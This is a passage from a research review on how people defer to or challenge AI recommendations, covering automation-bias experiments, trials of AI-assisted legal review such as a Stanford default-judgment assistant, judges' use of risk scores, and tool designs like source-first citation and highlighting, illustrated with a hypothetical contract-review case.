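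Results like this are common. Recchia and colleagues summarise a review by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, in which people working with AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. Working together tended to reduce accuracy on decisions but improve results when creating content, which is more encouraging for drafting a clause with AI than for approving its advice. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people, working alone, were more accurate than the AI.

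### How far people follow wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people respond to an AI assistant that is often wrong. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where someone hands part of the work to a tool but keeps thinking about the answer. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people look past a tempting first answer. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

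Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT inside the survey or ignore it. Hidden instructions from the researchers made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

The first experiment involved 359 people in a laboratory. Those without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 71.0% for those with it when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer wrongly. People with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half the questions, and then followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident, at 77 on a 100-point scale compared with 65 for people working alone, and their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers.

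The figure of 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many participants would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The drop in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. It means that people given faulty advice missed almost a third of the questions they would otherwise have got right. Good advice raised scores by more than faulty advice lowered them. Although the chatbot was wrong half the time, people who had it scored about 51% overall, some five points higher than people without it.

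Reviewers can also reject a wrong answer without finding the right one. Over all three experiments, when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They found the right answer 19.7% of the time, and in the remaining 7.1% they rejected the advice but still got the question wrong. So *w* was about 20%, even though participants rejected the wrong advice about 27% of the time. Similarly, if a lawyer rejects a wrong recommendation and negotiates a higher cap in clause 14, but leaves the exception in Schedule 3, the company still has no protection against a recall.

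### Which errors people catch

Reviewers' chance of catching an error depends heavily on what they have to understand. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. On each screen, the workers saw a table and a value and judged whether the value was correct. The researchers had planted the errors.

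Workers caught 82% of simple copying errors, such as two swapped digits, and 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting an error required understanding the rules for which figures count, they caught only 31%. To recognize one value as correct, workers had to understand the two ways of reporting emissions from purchased electricity, and just 21% accepted it. They spent about the same time on wrong values as on correct ones, a little under a minute.

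These errors roughly parallel those in legal work. Copying errors resemble a citation that doesn't exist, and a value from the wrong column resembles the Iowa case presented as binding in Virginia. The exception in Schedule 3 is closer to the errors that most workers missed, because a reader can read it without understanding its effect.

Beck and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without suggestions, so they can't say how many errors workers missed because they deferred to the suggestions and how many because the task was hard. The remedy depends on the cause, because warning a director about automation bias won't help him recognise an exception he doesn't understand.

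The researchers also varied how much effort it took to disagree. Half the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged one as wrong. They flagged fewer values than the other workers, accepting more wrong ones and rejecting fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared in a statistical model controlling for other factors. The extra work made people more reluctant to disagree but not less accurate overall. In the formula, *r* went up and *w* went down.

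A lawyer using the playbook tool also has to do more work to disagree than to agree. She can approve a green clause by moving on, but to overrule it she has to write the explanation and the new wording herself. As a result, she will probably overrule fewer green clauses and approve some that she should have challenged.

### Research that strengthens a wrong answer

Lawyers usually look things up when they judge a memo, which should expose errors. Recchia and colleagues tested this in a second experiment. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants read an answer written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4.

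The group with the list finished with 73% right and the group without it with 74%, so participants did no better after hours of research than if they had accepted every answer. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any claim in an answer. A solicitor who spends her ten checks on undisputed background could become more confident in a memo's conclusion in the same way.

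Another ten people did the research without seeing an AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. So seeing the answer may have made no difference on average, though ten people are too few to rule out a modest effect. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 58% and 50%. Strong researchers may do better by forming their own view first, but the experiment can't establish that, because these ten people were recruited separately.

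### Who defers most, and what reduces it

People who trust AI more are more likely to accept its errors. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, a one-standard-deviation increase in trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer, rather than correcting it, by about 4.4. Enjoying effortful thinking reduced those odds by about half, and doing well on a short intelligence test reduced them by almost two-thirds.

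Among the 1,230 workers who had taken an earlier survey, Beck and colleagues found that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. Sceptics were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct values. But four of the seven values that counted towards the score were wrong, so the scoring favoured sceptics. A firm that picked its most sceptical lawyers to review a tool that is right 90% of the time might lose more from their unnecessary changes than it gained from the errors they caught.

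Reviewers' beliefs about an AI may also affect how much they defer to it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, describes a study in which people who thought an AI was knowledgeable or intelligent took more of its advice. The study did not show that this belief caused them to take more advice.

The clearest improvement came in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people. Half received $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed more of the correct advice, 92.2% against 87.6%, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. But even with payment and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice answered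 84.8% of questions correctly when it was right and only 40.6% when it was wrong.

Payment alone seems to have less effect. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference in the emissions study. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, a later group of participants earned $15 for each correct answer and still became more confident in wrong ones. Neither paper reports giving people feedback after each answer, which suggests that feedback accounted for much of the effect in Shaw and Nave's study, although they didn't test it separately. Lawyers rarely get such feedback. If the freezer company's lawyer wrongly approves clause 14, she won't find out unless there is a recall, possibly years later.

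Reviewers may be better at catching a wrong recommendation when they also see the case against it. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. They did better than the other participants when the model's own answer was wrong. They also scored higher overall, at 73% against 69%, but that difference was not statistically significant. Designers can build a review tool that shows arguments for both answers.

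In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, participants who had only 30 seconds per question followed wrong advice about as often as those with no limit (72.3% against 74.6%). But when they rejected it, they were much less likely to find the right answer. The share of wrong advice they corrected was about 12 percentage points lower, at 6.2%. A lawyer with ten minutes left before a signing may still sense that a liability clause is wrong but not have time to work out what should replace it.

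### When people reject correct advice

Automation bias has an opposite, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperformed human forecasters. Other researchers have found that people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's on structured tasks. According to Beck and colleagues, the difficulty of the task and the person's knowledge of AI help determine which tendency is stronger, and experience can reduce distrust.

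A lawyer who has once caught her tool inventing a case may therefore reject sound advice later. Shaw and Nave's second experiment gives some idea of how much accuracy she could lose. Of the 485 participants, 170 consulted the chatbot once or never. Without a time limit, these participants got 51.5% right, while regular users got 80.0% right when the chatbot was correct and 20.4% when it was wrong. The chatbot was wrong half the time, so ignoring it did not lower overall scores. If it had been right 90% of the time and regular users had behaved the same way, they would have scored about 74%, more than twenty points above the people who ignored it.

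First impressions of an AI may matter little, at least over a short task. Beck and colleagues made the AI's first three values either all correct or all wrong, and found no meaningful difference in how workers handled the next seven. But an earlier study they cite found that people relied more on a system when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that the strength of automation bias varies with the task, the design of the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Recchia and colleagues summarise, found that a heavier mental load makes automation bias worse, but it also occurs when people have only one task to do. The rate at which people defer to a machine in one experiment therefore doesn't predict the rate in a different setting.

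### What carries over to lawyers

The 73% and 80% acceptance rates for wrong recommendations may not apply to lawyers. They come from people who solved puzzles for small sums, with no client or professional duty, using an assistant that was wrong half the time. Lawyers have more to lose and know more about the subject, which should raise *w*. None of the three sets of experiments tested professional accountability, so the size of its effect is unknown. Seniority may matter too. *Prior expertise may determine whether AI builds skills or substitutes for them* (Dolan, 2026) describes a trial with 133 US patent lawyers in which an AI writing assistant improved junior lawyers' drafts the most.

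The findings on confidence are more likely to apply to lawyers. Both in the puzzles and after long research, people's confidence in an answer was a poor guide to whether the AI was right, and lawyers have no obvious protection against this. They should also have trouble catching errors that can only be found by understanding the text, though they will understand more of the contract than a layperson does. The legal questions that Recchia and colleagues put to non-experts are a fairly close match for the director's situation. Consulting the model helped participants give more accurate answers than their own guesses, but not more accurate than the model's.

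A lawyer's advantage may increasingly come from having information that the tool lacks. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people using a chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people working alone. Part of the gain on factual questions seemed to come from people answering for themselves when they knew the answer and deferring to the chatbot when they didn't. That advantage shrinks as models answer more factual questions correctly. An AI tool may soon match the freezer company's lawyer on liability caps, but it won't have the information that a bad batch of boards is the company's most likely disaster unless someone provides it.

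These experiments are least informative about omission errors. In all three papers, participants had a specific answer to accept or reject, but the tool never mentioned Schedule 3, so the director has no answer about it to judge. The experiments also covered only short periods of use. The longest task had 48 questions, and the AI was wrong on a quarter of them. A lawyer whose tool makes one mistake in every hundred clauses could go for weeks without seeing one, and these experiments don't show how carefully she will be reading when one appears.

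## What trials of legal work show

Researchers have also run trials in which people trained in law do legal tasks. Most of these trials only time the work and grade the result, but one at Stanford also recorded what reviewers did when an AI recommendation was wrong. It used debt cases from a court in Los Angeles, and the researchers first checked how well the court's staff reviewed such cases without AI.

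### Four minutes per case

When a company sues over an unpaid debt and the debtor doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, which lets it win without a trial. Debtors respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so the court's staff are usually the only check on the claim. Staff receive as many as 30,000 of these requests a year. The court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each, in which they have to verify more than a dozen legal requirements in a file of about 55 pages.

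For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge and colleagues at Stanford audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from lenders. Three law students trained by a practising lawyer checked each case file against a written checklist, which took each student about 14 minutes. Their majority view became the answer key.

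According to this key, 4% of the cases had a defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed after the legal deadline. In 10%, the amounts were inconsistent and the court should have reduced the award. In 32%, the company should have corrected another kind of error before judgment. The student checkers agreed with one another on 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the requirement, so some of the less clear defects are open to dispute.

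In the audit's random sample of 92 requests, the court had refused none, although six had defects that should have barred judgment. The court's attorneys had legal training, the full file and a judge who could refuse requests. But they were short of time, and with no debtor present, they may also have had little reason to look more closely.

### Reviewing with an assistant

The Stanford researchers then built an AI assistant for this work, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and cites the passages in the file that support its answer.

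The researchers recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training, designed with one of the court's attorneys. They split the students at random between two rooms and gave each student 12 cases to review. All the students had the case files and a checklist of seven requirements, but only those in one room had the AI assistant's recommendations.

Averaged over the seven requirements, students with the assistant were right about 93.7% of the time, compared with about 88.4% for students without it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points (6.0% in relative terms). Errors fell by almost half. Students with the assistant were also 25.9% faster, saving about 13 seconds per requirement. They took a little over four minutes per case to check all seven, while the other group took nearly six.

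The assistant alone averaged 92.7%. The students who used it did slightly better than if they had accepted all its recommendations, though the difference was not statistically significant. People in the chatbot experiment by Recchia and colleagues did worse than the model alone. The Stanford students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. If they caught just over half, the team-accuracy formula implies that they also replaced about 3% of its correct recommendations with wrong answers.

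They still accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students in the other room had got right. The assistant therefore misled a few people who would have done better without it, but it helped more people than it misled. Users' confidence rose by only about two points on a 100-point scale, which could easily be chance.

The assistant helped most when an answer was slow to find but quick to check. For example, students without it had to search pages of account records for the date of a debtor's last payment, while students with it could open the cited page. Errors on this requirement fell by 47% and review time by 34%. Results were similar for the debtor's address and for the balance when the lender wrote off the debt. When students had to check whether the amounts in the request matched those in the original complaint, errors fell by only 5%. The assistant alone did better on that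 requirement than the students using it.

### Defects found and missed

These accuracy figures are weak evidence of whether the students could find defects, because most of the requirements were satisfied. In the comparison, each group's 204 reviews contained 1,428 answers, and the correct answer was "not satisfied" for only 89 of them. A student who marked everything "satisfied" would have scored about 94%, the same as the students with the assistant, but would have found no defects.

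Researchers call the share of real defects that reviewers catch "recall". The table gives it for the five requirements that had any defects.

| Requirement | Defects | Recall without AI | Recall with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date proved, and claim filed in time | 32 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Debtor's address proved | 19 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Request matches the complaint | 18 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Balance proved | 14 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
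| Ownership of the debt proved | 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Overall, students caught 67 of the 89 defects without the assistant and 75 with it. Six of the eight extra catches involved the requirement that the request match the complaint. Those six are weaker evidence than six separate defects would be, because several students could review the same case and one defect could count more than once. The Stanford researchers trace the changes in the first three rows of the table to one or two cases. Their trial is too small to show whether the assistant helps people find defects.

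It gives much better evidence that the assistant led people to reject fewer valid claims. The published rates imply that, on these five requirements, students without the assistant wrongly rejected about 128 items and students with it about 70. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from this drop. Reducing wrongful rejections would help the court little if staff already approve nearly everything.

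The ten-minute time limit makes the results harder to interpret. When it expired, the website marked every unfinished requirement "satisfied". Since about 94% of answers should have been "satisfied", running out of time barely lowered a student's accuracy, but the student missed any defect in the unfinished part. If the slower group ran out of time more often, the rule would have lowered its recall while inflating its accuracy. The rule does resemble practice, though. If the freezer company's director signs before its lawyer reaches Schedule 3, the company has still accepted that schedule.

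Ten minutes is also two and a half times as long as the court's attorneys spend. The researchers suggest that with a shorter limit, people working without the assistant might miss more defects, which would make the assistant more useful. But if both groups used all the time available, the assistant would save no time.

Extra time and a checklist may matter more than the AI. Among cases with defects serious enough to bar judgment, students rejected 73% without the assistant and 82% with it. The court had rejected none of its six. The comparison with the court is not controlled, because the students knew they were in a study and the cases were not identical. But the gap between the court and the unaided students is far larger than the gap between the two groups of students, and the court could adopt a checklist without buying any software.

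The checklist also limits what we can learn from the Stanford trial about omissions. The assistant had to answer all seven questions in every case, so it could answer one wrongly but not leave one out. The trial therefore included no error like that of the tool that approved clause 14, which never raised the question of recall costs.

### Speed, quality and accuracy

Other trials have measured finished work rather than review. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) tested GPT-4 with 59 law students in the summer of 2023. After about two hours of training videos, each student did two tasks with GPT-4 and two without. The professors graded the work without knowing which tasks the students had done with GPT-4.

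| Task | Change in grade with GPT-4 (4-point scale) | Average time without GPT-4 | Average time with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a court complaint | +0.17 | 161 minutes | 122 minutes |
| Draft a contract | +0.24 | 70 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Write part of an employee handbook | +0.07 | 37 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Write a memo to a client | −0.07 | 244 minutes | 216 minutes |

All four time savings were statistically significant, but the improvement in grades was significant only for the contract. The recorded times include any checking the students did, so the savings count against the strong form of Yuvaraj's paradox, in which verification uses up the time that AI saves. But students were told that the client was sensitive to fees and that they should stop once they felt comfortable handing the work to a supervisor, so some may have stopped too early.

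The paradox looks stronger for the client memo. Students had to read four cases and advise a company whether to put an allergen warning on its product. GPT-4 saved them only 12% of their time, and their grades did not improve. The contract, between a homeowner and a house painter, was much easier to check because the students already had the terms and only needed to write them up.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. They gave 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan six assignments to complete with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview or with Vincent AI. o1-preview was an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI is a legal product that retrieves sources. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial, and OpenAI and Vincent's owner gave the students free access to the tools.

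LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), which covered an earlier draft of the study, reports that the quality of students' work improved on four of the six assignments, by about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. Students also finished five of the six assignments faster. These results are better than GPT-4's, but the improvements were mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis on three assignments.

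The evidence on accuracy was mixed. The one clear gain came when students used o1-preview to analyse a single document supplied with the assignment. If AI makes a memo clearer and better organised but no more accurate, a supervising lawyer loses one of the signs she has relied on to decide which memos to read closely.

Students who used o1-preview submitted work with 11 hallucinations in total, compared with three for those who used Vincent AI. If the researchers divided the assignments evenly, that is about one for every 23 assignments with o1-preview and one for every 85 with Vincent AI. An earlier summary of *AI-Powered Lawyering* said the Vincent AI figure was roughly the same as for students without AI, who also made up some authorities or facts. These totals include only the hallucinations that remained after whatever checking the students did, so they can't be used to calculate what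 share the students caught.

Neither trial is much help with the freezer contract. The only business task in the later trial was drafting a non-disclosure agreement, and neither tool improved the quality of that work. Nobody in either trial reviewed a contract written by the other side, where the danger is a term the reader didn't choose and may not notice.

### Understanding the law and revising the memo

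A reviewer who lets AI summarise the law may understand it less well and so be worse at judging the next recommendation. Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz tested this with about 100 second- and third-year law students at Minnesota in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, released in April 2026. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, the trial's four tasks all concerned an obscure area of property law.

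Students had up to 75 minutes to write a memo setting out the rule from five legal sources. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and half worked without AI. Everyone then answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources. Next, they had an hour to write a second memo applying the rule to a client's problem, again without AI. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

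Students who started with AI wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and finished them sooner. They showed no loss of comprehension afterwards, and when they applied the rule without AI, they did better than the other students. The researchers had expected them to struggle without it.

Schwarcz argues in the American Arbitration Association's podcast interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that AI gave students a better grasp of the rule, and that they kept it. The later advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first memo, which fits this explanation. But students could consult their first memo while they wrote the second, so some may have been working from better notes. The multiple-choice test measured what they remembered more directly, and it showed only that early AI use did no harm.

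They had also used AI under favourable conditions, with instructions to read the sources, check Gemini's summary against them and ask follow-up questions about anything unclear. The trial is good evidence that lawyers can work this way without losing their understanding of the law, but it provides little evidence about lawyers who read only the summary.

In the final revision, students with weak memos improved them, but many with strong memos made them slightly worse. Schwarcz's explanation, which he calls speculation, is that by then the students were tired and short of time, and deferred too much to Gemini. He says AI can change a sentence in ways that blur its meaning, and that writers easily miss this because they already know what they meant.

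The freezer company's lawyer could make the same mistake. Suppose she writes to the director, "The cap will not cover a recall unless we delete paragraph 6 of Schedule 3", and asks an AI tool to improve the wording. The tool returns "Recall costs may fall outside the cap, and we suggest revisiting Schedule 3." She sends this version because it reads well and she knows what it refers to, but the director receives a suggestion instead of a warning.

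The trial can't show how much of the decline Gemini caused, because no group revised its memos without AI. Some decline was likely anyway, since grades depend partly on luck and memos chosen for their high marks tend to score a little lower when marked again. For the same reason, the weakest memos tend to score higher.

Several of the older studies also found that AI helped weaker participants most. Choi and colleagues saw this pattern on the tasks where GPT-4 was useful, although it saved strong and weak students about the same amount of time. According to Schwarcz, the later tools helped strong students too, and the poor results on revision may be due more to the task than to the model. A firm could act on that now by letting its lawyers use AI early in an assignment but not on a finished memo.

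### Judges who stopped listening

No participant in these trials did more than a dozen tasks, which is too few to show how reliance changes over months of use. Courts have longer experience with risk scores, which estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date, based on facts such as age and criminal record. Most of these scores come from simple statistical formulas, not language models, but here too a judge receives a recommendation and can reject it.

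Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied a sentencing score that Virginia introduced in 2003 to help judges keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that Virginia judges often overrode the recommendations and that the score's influence on sentences fell over time. This decline is contrary to the expectation that people defer more to a tool as they get used to it.

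Not every override corrected an error. Judges departed from the score partly based on offenders' age, employment and marital status, usually toward leniency, but they also gave black offenders longer sentences than the score implied. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had followed every recommendation, fewer people would have gone to prison and slightly more would have reoffended. Some judges may have understood this and preferred more imprisonment and slightly less reoffending.

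In a field trial of 1,891 cases, researchers also tested a different score, one used to decide whether to release people before trial. Judges who saw the score followed it 70% of the time, but they made no fewer mistakes about who would reoffend than judges who did not see it. A judge who would have released someone anyway still counts as following a recommendation to release, so the 70% does not measure how often judges deferred to the score.

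Overriding the score improved some judges' decisions and worsened others'. In a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, which the review also describes, a minority did better than the algorithm because they paid attention to violent charges and aggravating circumstances that it did not fully account for. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct. Extra information improved the decision only if the judge knew which parts of it mattered. The freezer company's lawyer likewise has to work out what matters when she learns that the customer has bad reviews online and that the last batch of boards had a faulty capacitor.

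Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence doesn't suggest judges rely too heavily on risk scores, and that this should calm fears of automation bias in court. That conclusion is fair for risk scores but applies poorly to contract review. A judge hears the case with or without a score, and can form a view of the defendant and disagree with the score. A lawyer may use an AI contract tool instead of reading the contract, and then she has no view of her own to compare with the recommendation.

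### Practising lawyers and planted errors

Almost everyone in the trials of AI-assisted legal work was a student. The patent-drafting trial with 133 lawyers is an exception, but it measured draft quality. The Stanford paper also mentions a test in which four intellectual property lawyers used AI to check the licences on datasets. The lawyers saved a lot of time, but the test did not measure whether accuracy changed.

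Money is one reason for this. Schwarcz says he would like to test experienced lawyers, but he would need about 100 of them for three hours each and hasn't found the funds. He expects them to get more from AI than students do, because senior lawyers spend much of their time judging other people's work. That is plausible, but the Los Angeles court's experience is a reason for caution. Its attorneys had far more experience of debt cases than the students, and the requests they reviewed in four minutes all went through.

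None of these trials planted known errors in AI recommendations and counted how many the lawyers found, which would directly measure how well lawyers review them. The closest legal example that Williams cites tested software, not lawyers. Researchers inserted errors into the citations of legal briefs and ran AI systems designed to find them. The most sensitive system found 83% of the errors but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. The systems reliably caught nonexistent cases, but not wrong page references or misdescribed authorities. These trials do not show that lawyers miss the same kinds of errors, though the effort of checking makes it likely.

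A trial with lawyers would have to be fairly large. Suppose researchers want to test whether a new review screen raises the share of lawyers who find a planted error from 40% to 60%. With one error per lawyer, they would need about 97 lawyers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the error were also as rare as it might be in practice, say one clause in a hundred, each lawyer would have to review a hundred clauses. At three minutes per clause, the trial would take about 970 hours of lawyers' time. Planting more errors would reduce those hours, but lawyers who keep finding mistakes will start looking for them.

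The Stanford trial relied on the mistakes its assistant happened to make. Only about 100 of the 1,428 recommendations in the comparison were wrong, and these included both false alarms and missed defects. Recommendations to approve something defective, as with clause 14, were even rarer.

Better models will make such errors even harder to study. These trials used GPT-4, o1-preview, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have all overtaken. If a tool is right 99% of the time and reviewers catch half of its errors, their review improves accuracy only if they spoil less than about 0.5% of its correct answers. The Stanford students apparently spoiled around 3%. Reviewers might trust a better tool more and spoil fewer correct answers, but they might also catch fewer of its mistakes.

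The Stanford researchers are planning a year-long study with the Los Angeles court. Its staff handle hundreds of cases and get feedback from judges, so over the year they could learn where the assistant tends to fail, but they could also stop opening the passages it cites.

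## Tools and working practices that make challenge possible

A tool can support its recommendation by explaining why it is right or by giving evidence the reader can check. A persuasive explanation tends to make people accept a recommendation whether or not it is correct. Evidence can help them reject a wrong one, but only if they look at it and it covers the point the tool got wrong.

### Explanations and evidence

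*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the two. The researchers asked 308 people factual questions that few could answer unaided, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI assistant answered each question, sometimes wrongly, and the researchers varied what came with the answer.

| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
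|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong. Sources alone made them accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, but most of the reduction in wrong answers accepted disappeared when an explanation was added.

Participants clicked a source only 22% to 28% of the time, so reading the sources may not explain the whole effect. The links also led to generally accurate pages, which could expose a wrong answer, whereas a link to clause 14 would only seem to confirm the tool's recommendation.

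Other experiments suggest that explanations don't help people tell good advice from bad. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues had 320 people predict incomes and exam results with an AI's help. Explanations led people to follow the AI more often but did not make them more accurate, and much of the increase occurred when the AI was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

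*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) proposes a theory that would account for such results, which is that an explanation helps only as far as it lets the reader verify the answer. The theory also fits an experiment in which explanations did help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right on six out of ten. People who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its mistakes, while those who also saw its explanation corrected 47.5%. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can test each step of the explanation against the question. A lawyer can't test an explanation that clause 14 matches company policy in the same way, because the fact that disproves it is forty pages away.

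People are more likely to check evidence that is easy to reach. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that users of several chatbots hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues put two evidence documents in the same window as each AI verdict, and 64% of their 208 participants opened both documents for every claim they assessed.

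Among people who saw no written explanation, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. Explanations did not make people follow wrong verdicts significantly more often, perhaps because the explanations referred to specific passages in the evidence. Participants still followed about 36% of the wrong verdicts. The experiment can't show how much the evidence helped, because everyone had it.

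A contract tool should show the full clause and the surrounding text next to its recommendation, instead of linking to a long file. This will at least save time. In *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a reading system that links AI interpretations to passages in court judgments. Sixteen readers without legal training finished their tasks faster with it than with an ordinary PDF, but they did not reliably understand the judgments better.

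### Finding the evidence before writing

Many AI tools write an answer and its citations together, or write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. Slobodkin and colleagues proposed the reverse order in *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), and the Stanford researchers used it for their court assistant. As *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* describes it, the assistant works through each legal requirement in five steps:

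1. It retrieves the pages of the case file that best match a search written for that requirement. It takes either four or ten pages, depending on the requirement.
2. A language model copies out the quotations and tables that it needs to decide the point.
3. Matching software looks for each extract in the original file, allowing for small differences such as spacing. When it finds one, it replaces the model's version with text copied directly from the file.
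4. The software discards any extract that it can't find.
5. The model receives the remaining extracts and writes its recommendation from them, with citations.

The third and fourth steps catch invented quotations. In *What Are the Facts?* (2025), checking extracted text against the original criminal judgments effectively eliminated invented passages. The method also produces much shorter citations, which Slobodkin and colleagues found cut people's fact-checking time by almost half.

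A genuine quotation can still mislead if it leaves words out. *GRACE* (2026), a set of questions on Canadian law, reports that its model often joined separate excerpts from a statute and omitted the words between them. It accepts these quotations because they were legally valid. But if a contract said "liability shall not exceed the fees paid, except for Recall Costs, in any year", a model could join the words on either side of the exception and omit the exception itself. A tool that allows joined quotations should at least show the reader where words are missing.

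The model can also draw a wrong conclusion from an accurate quotation. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model extracted the authorities cited in 50 judgments and stated why the judge had cited each one. After a filter had removed invented citations, human annotators found that about 80% of the stated reasons were right. The other 20% were wrong reasons for citing real authorities, which the filter could not detect.

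The method's other weakness is that it doesn't detect relevant text the tool failed to retrieve. Suppose the tool retrieves ten of the freezer contract's sixty pages, including clause 14 but not Schedule 3. The model quotes the cap, the software confirms that the quotation matches the contract word for word, and the model recommends accepting the clause. The lawyer receives a wrong recommendation with an accurate citation, which may reassure her more than no citation would.

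A second search could fix this. In the Stanford assistant, later steps can use information that earlier steps found. A contract tool could likewise take the clause number from the first search and search all sixty pages for "clause 14", "liability" and "recall", which would retrieve Schedule 3. The model could then check whether each passage found removes the cap. The tool could also list the pages it took nothing from, so that the lawyer knows where to start reading.

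### Highlighting and summaries

A tool can also mark up the original document instead of replacing it with a summary. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches with 206 students from nine US law schools. Each student read three complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) and answered detailed questions about them. The students worked with AI highlighting, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither. The highlighting shaded the words that had most influenced the model's summary.

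Students with highlighting alone took just under 16 minutes on average, 30% less than those without AI, who took just over 22. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in all four groups, and the researchers found no loss of quality on their other measures. Summaries alone made students neither faster nor more accurate. Students with both highlighting and summaries took longer than those with only highlighting, though the evidence for that difference was weaker.

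The summaries may have failed because they were too short. One included only the claim that the defendant had wrongfully tried to collect a debt by giving the plaintiff false information, but one question was which state the debt collector had an address in. A longer summary might have saved more time.

The experiment also can't show whether highlighting helps people catch a tool's mistakes, because the researchers used only complaints for which two attorneys had judged the AI's summary fit to publish. They collected the data in early 2022 with a commercial tool from Thomson Reuters, where two of them worked.

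A clear advantage of highlighting is that it keeps the whole document in front of the reviewer. In a companion study, Nielsen and colleagues found that students divided their time between the parts of a complaint the same way with or without highlighting. Swoopes and colleagues showed legal professionals a similar prototype, which fades the less important words of a text without removing any. If a tool like this misjudged Schedule 3, the lawyer would still see the recall exception in pale grey, whereas a summary that made the same mistake would leave it out.

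### Forming a view first

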